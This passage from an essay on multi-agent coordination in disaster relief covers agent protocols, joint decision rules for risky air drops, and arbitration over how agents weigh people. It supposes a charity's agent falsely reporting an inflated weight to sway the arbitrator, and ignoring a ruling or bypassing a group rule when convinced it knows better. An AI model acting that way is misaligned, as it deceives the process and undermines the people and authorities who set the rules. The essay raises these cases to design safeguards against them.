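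A2A supports extensions, so developers could add voting or debate to it. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed such an extension by mid-2026, though they thought the gap might narrow within a year. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (October 2026) relies on A2A to carry negotiation, conflict resolution and consensus-seeking between agents, but notes that the A2A specification doesn't define any of them.

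The standards also don't prevent the confusion over kits. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering messages and setting their format, but little for clarifying what the messages mean. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that asks another to book a flight to New York. The message format doesn't ensure that both agents mean the same thing by "New York". An older standard, FIPA-ACL, let agents name the vocabulary they were using, but gave them no way to reconcile two vocabularies.

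As Kang and Diponegoro describe them, none of the five standards gives agents a common way to state how they weigh one person's good against another's. This isn't necessarily a defect. People can vote by post without the post office having rules for elections, and Kang and Diponegoro accept that agents could send votes as ordinary messages. But agents from different developers would still have to agree on what counts as a vote, who may cast one and what happens after the vote.

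### Actions that one agent could take alone

On the third day, people on a hillside run short of water. Any of the four agents could drop some from the air, but the slope is unstable, and a crowd gathering to collect the water might be caught in a landslide. If each agent decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse makes a bad drop more likely.

The agents could agree on a decision rule for a short list of dangerous actions, including drops on unstable ground. Each agent first submits its evidence and its estimate of the action's value without seeing the others' estimates. The agents then read each other's evidence and submit new estimates. If the average of the new estimates is above zero by a set time, one agent takes the action. Otherwise, they all hold back or, if the estimates are far apart, ask a human official to decide.

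Following such a rule takes time, so it should cover only a short list of actions. Suppose the delay makes each drop worth 2 units less, and the rule prevents one bad drop in every twenty drops. If a bad drop does 100 units of harm, the rule prevents an average of 5 units of harm per drop, which outweighs the 2 units lost to the delay. If the agents could quickly undo most of the damage, so that a bad drop did only 10 units of harm, the rule would prevent just half a unit per drop and would not be worth the delay. Hammond and colleagues suggest building ways to undo agents' actions, which would leave fewer actions that need a joint decision.

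Like voting, the rule helps little if the agents all make the same mistake, perhaps because their map of the slope is outdated. They may also have learned from each other's earlier decisions, as the radiologists and their AI system did, and so increasingly agree without becoming more accurate. A human who saw the slope that morning could be more useful than a fifth agent.

This rule is partly self-enforcing, because the others' estimates will often change a dissenting agent's mind. But if the charity's agent has read everything and still believes the drop would save many lives, it has the same kind of reason to break the rule as the nurse with the scarce drug. The agents could prevent this by setting up the aircraft so that none can release a load without a code from a second agent. The two governments, which control the airspace, could also require approval for each drop. In either case,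 somebody with authority over the aircraft would have to set up the safeguard before the emergency and include a quick way for an agent with decisive new evidence to bypass it.

### When the agents weigh people differently

By the fourth day there is fuel for only 12 more flights. A flight to the valley helps 100 people, while a flight to the mountain villages helps 40 people who are much worse off. In the original scenario, the charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, and the carrier wants to use its aircraft efficiently. Without the profit motive, the carrier's preference for efficiency is also a moral view, since it means helping as many people as possible with each flight.

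Suppose the charity's agent counts each mountain villager three times because of their greater need. It then values a mountain flight at 120 and a valley flight at 100, so it would send all 12 flights to the mountains. All four agents agree about the facts, but the other three count everyone once and would send all 12 flights to the valley.

They could ask an arbitrator to choose one weight for the mountain villagers, which all four would then use. Each agent reports its own weight, the arbitrator combines the reports, and the result determines where the flights go. The details of this procedure matter a great deal:

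- If the arbitrator takes the average of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the weight is 1.5. A mountain flight is then worth 60, and all the flights go to the valley. But if the charity's agent falsely reports a weight of 8, the average rises to 2.75, a mountain flight is worth 110, and all the flights go to the mountains.
- If the arbitrator takes the median, the weight is 1 whatever the charity's agent reports. It has no reason to exaggerate, but its view also has no effect.
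- If the arbitrator instead lets each agent direct three flights, nine go to the valley and three to the mountains. These flights help 1,020 people, compared with 1,200 if all of them go to the valley.

The third procedure seems the fairest to the agents, but they aren't the ones who need help. Its outcome also depends on how many agents there are, and Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can easily copy software agents. If the carrier used nine agents instead of one, there would be 12 agents with one flight each, and only one flight would go to the mountains. Giving the shares to the four organisations would be better, though the villagers would still have no say.

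Trivedi and colleagues argue that any objective favours some values over others, and that people should be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, partly because those affected often know things that the decision-maker doesn't. Their argument is strong here because the agents' weights presumably come from how their developers trained them, and the villagers have no reason to accept a developer's idea of how much they should count. An arbitrator should therefore answer to a public body that people in both the valley and the mountains can appeal to.

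The agents could avoid arbitration by putting one agent in charge of all the flights. Hammond and colleagues regard a single agent that acts for several principals as a partial solution to problems between agents. A single agent would remove the risk of mismatched flights, but someone would still have to decide how much weight it gave to the mountain villagers.

Whether a ruling is self-enforcing depends on who controls the resources. If the charity has all the supplies and the carrier has all the aircraft, they need each other, as Ada and Mo did, so each would follow a ruling it disliked. If the charity has its own supplies and aircraft, its agent can ignore a ruling for the valley and fly to the mountains, where it thinks each flight does 20 units more good. The governments could enforce the ruling by refusing the agent fuel or permission to land. Its developer could also train it to obey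 every fair ruling, even when the ruling is bad.

The two governments would have to choose the procedure and the arbitrator, because companies can't settle these among themselves as easily as they can agree on a message format. Preferably, the governments would choose before the next earthquake, while nobody knows which towns and villages will need help.
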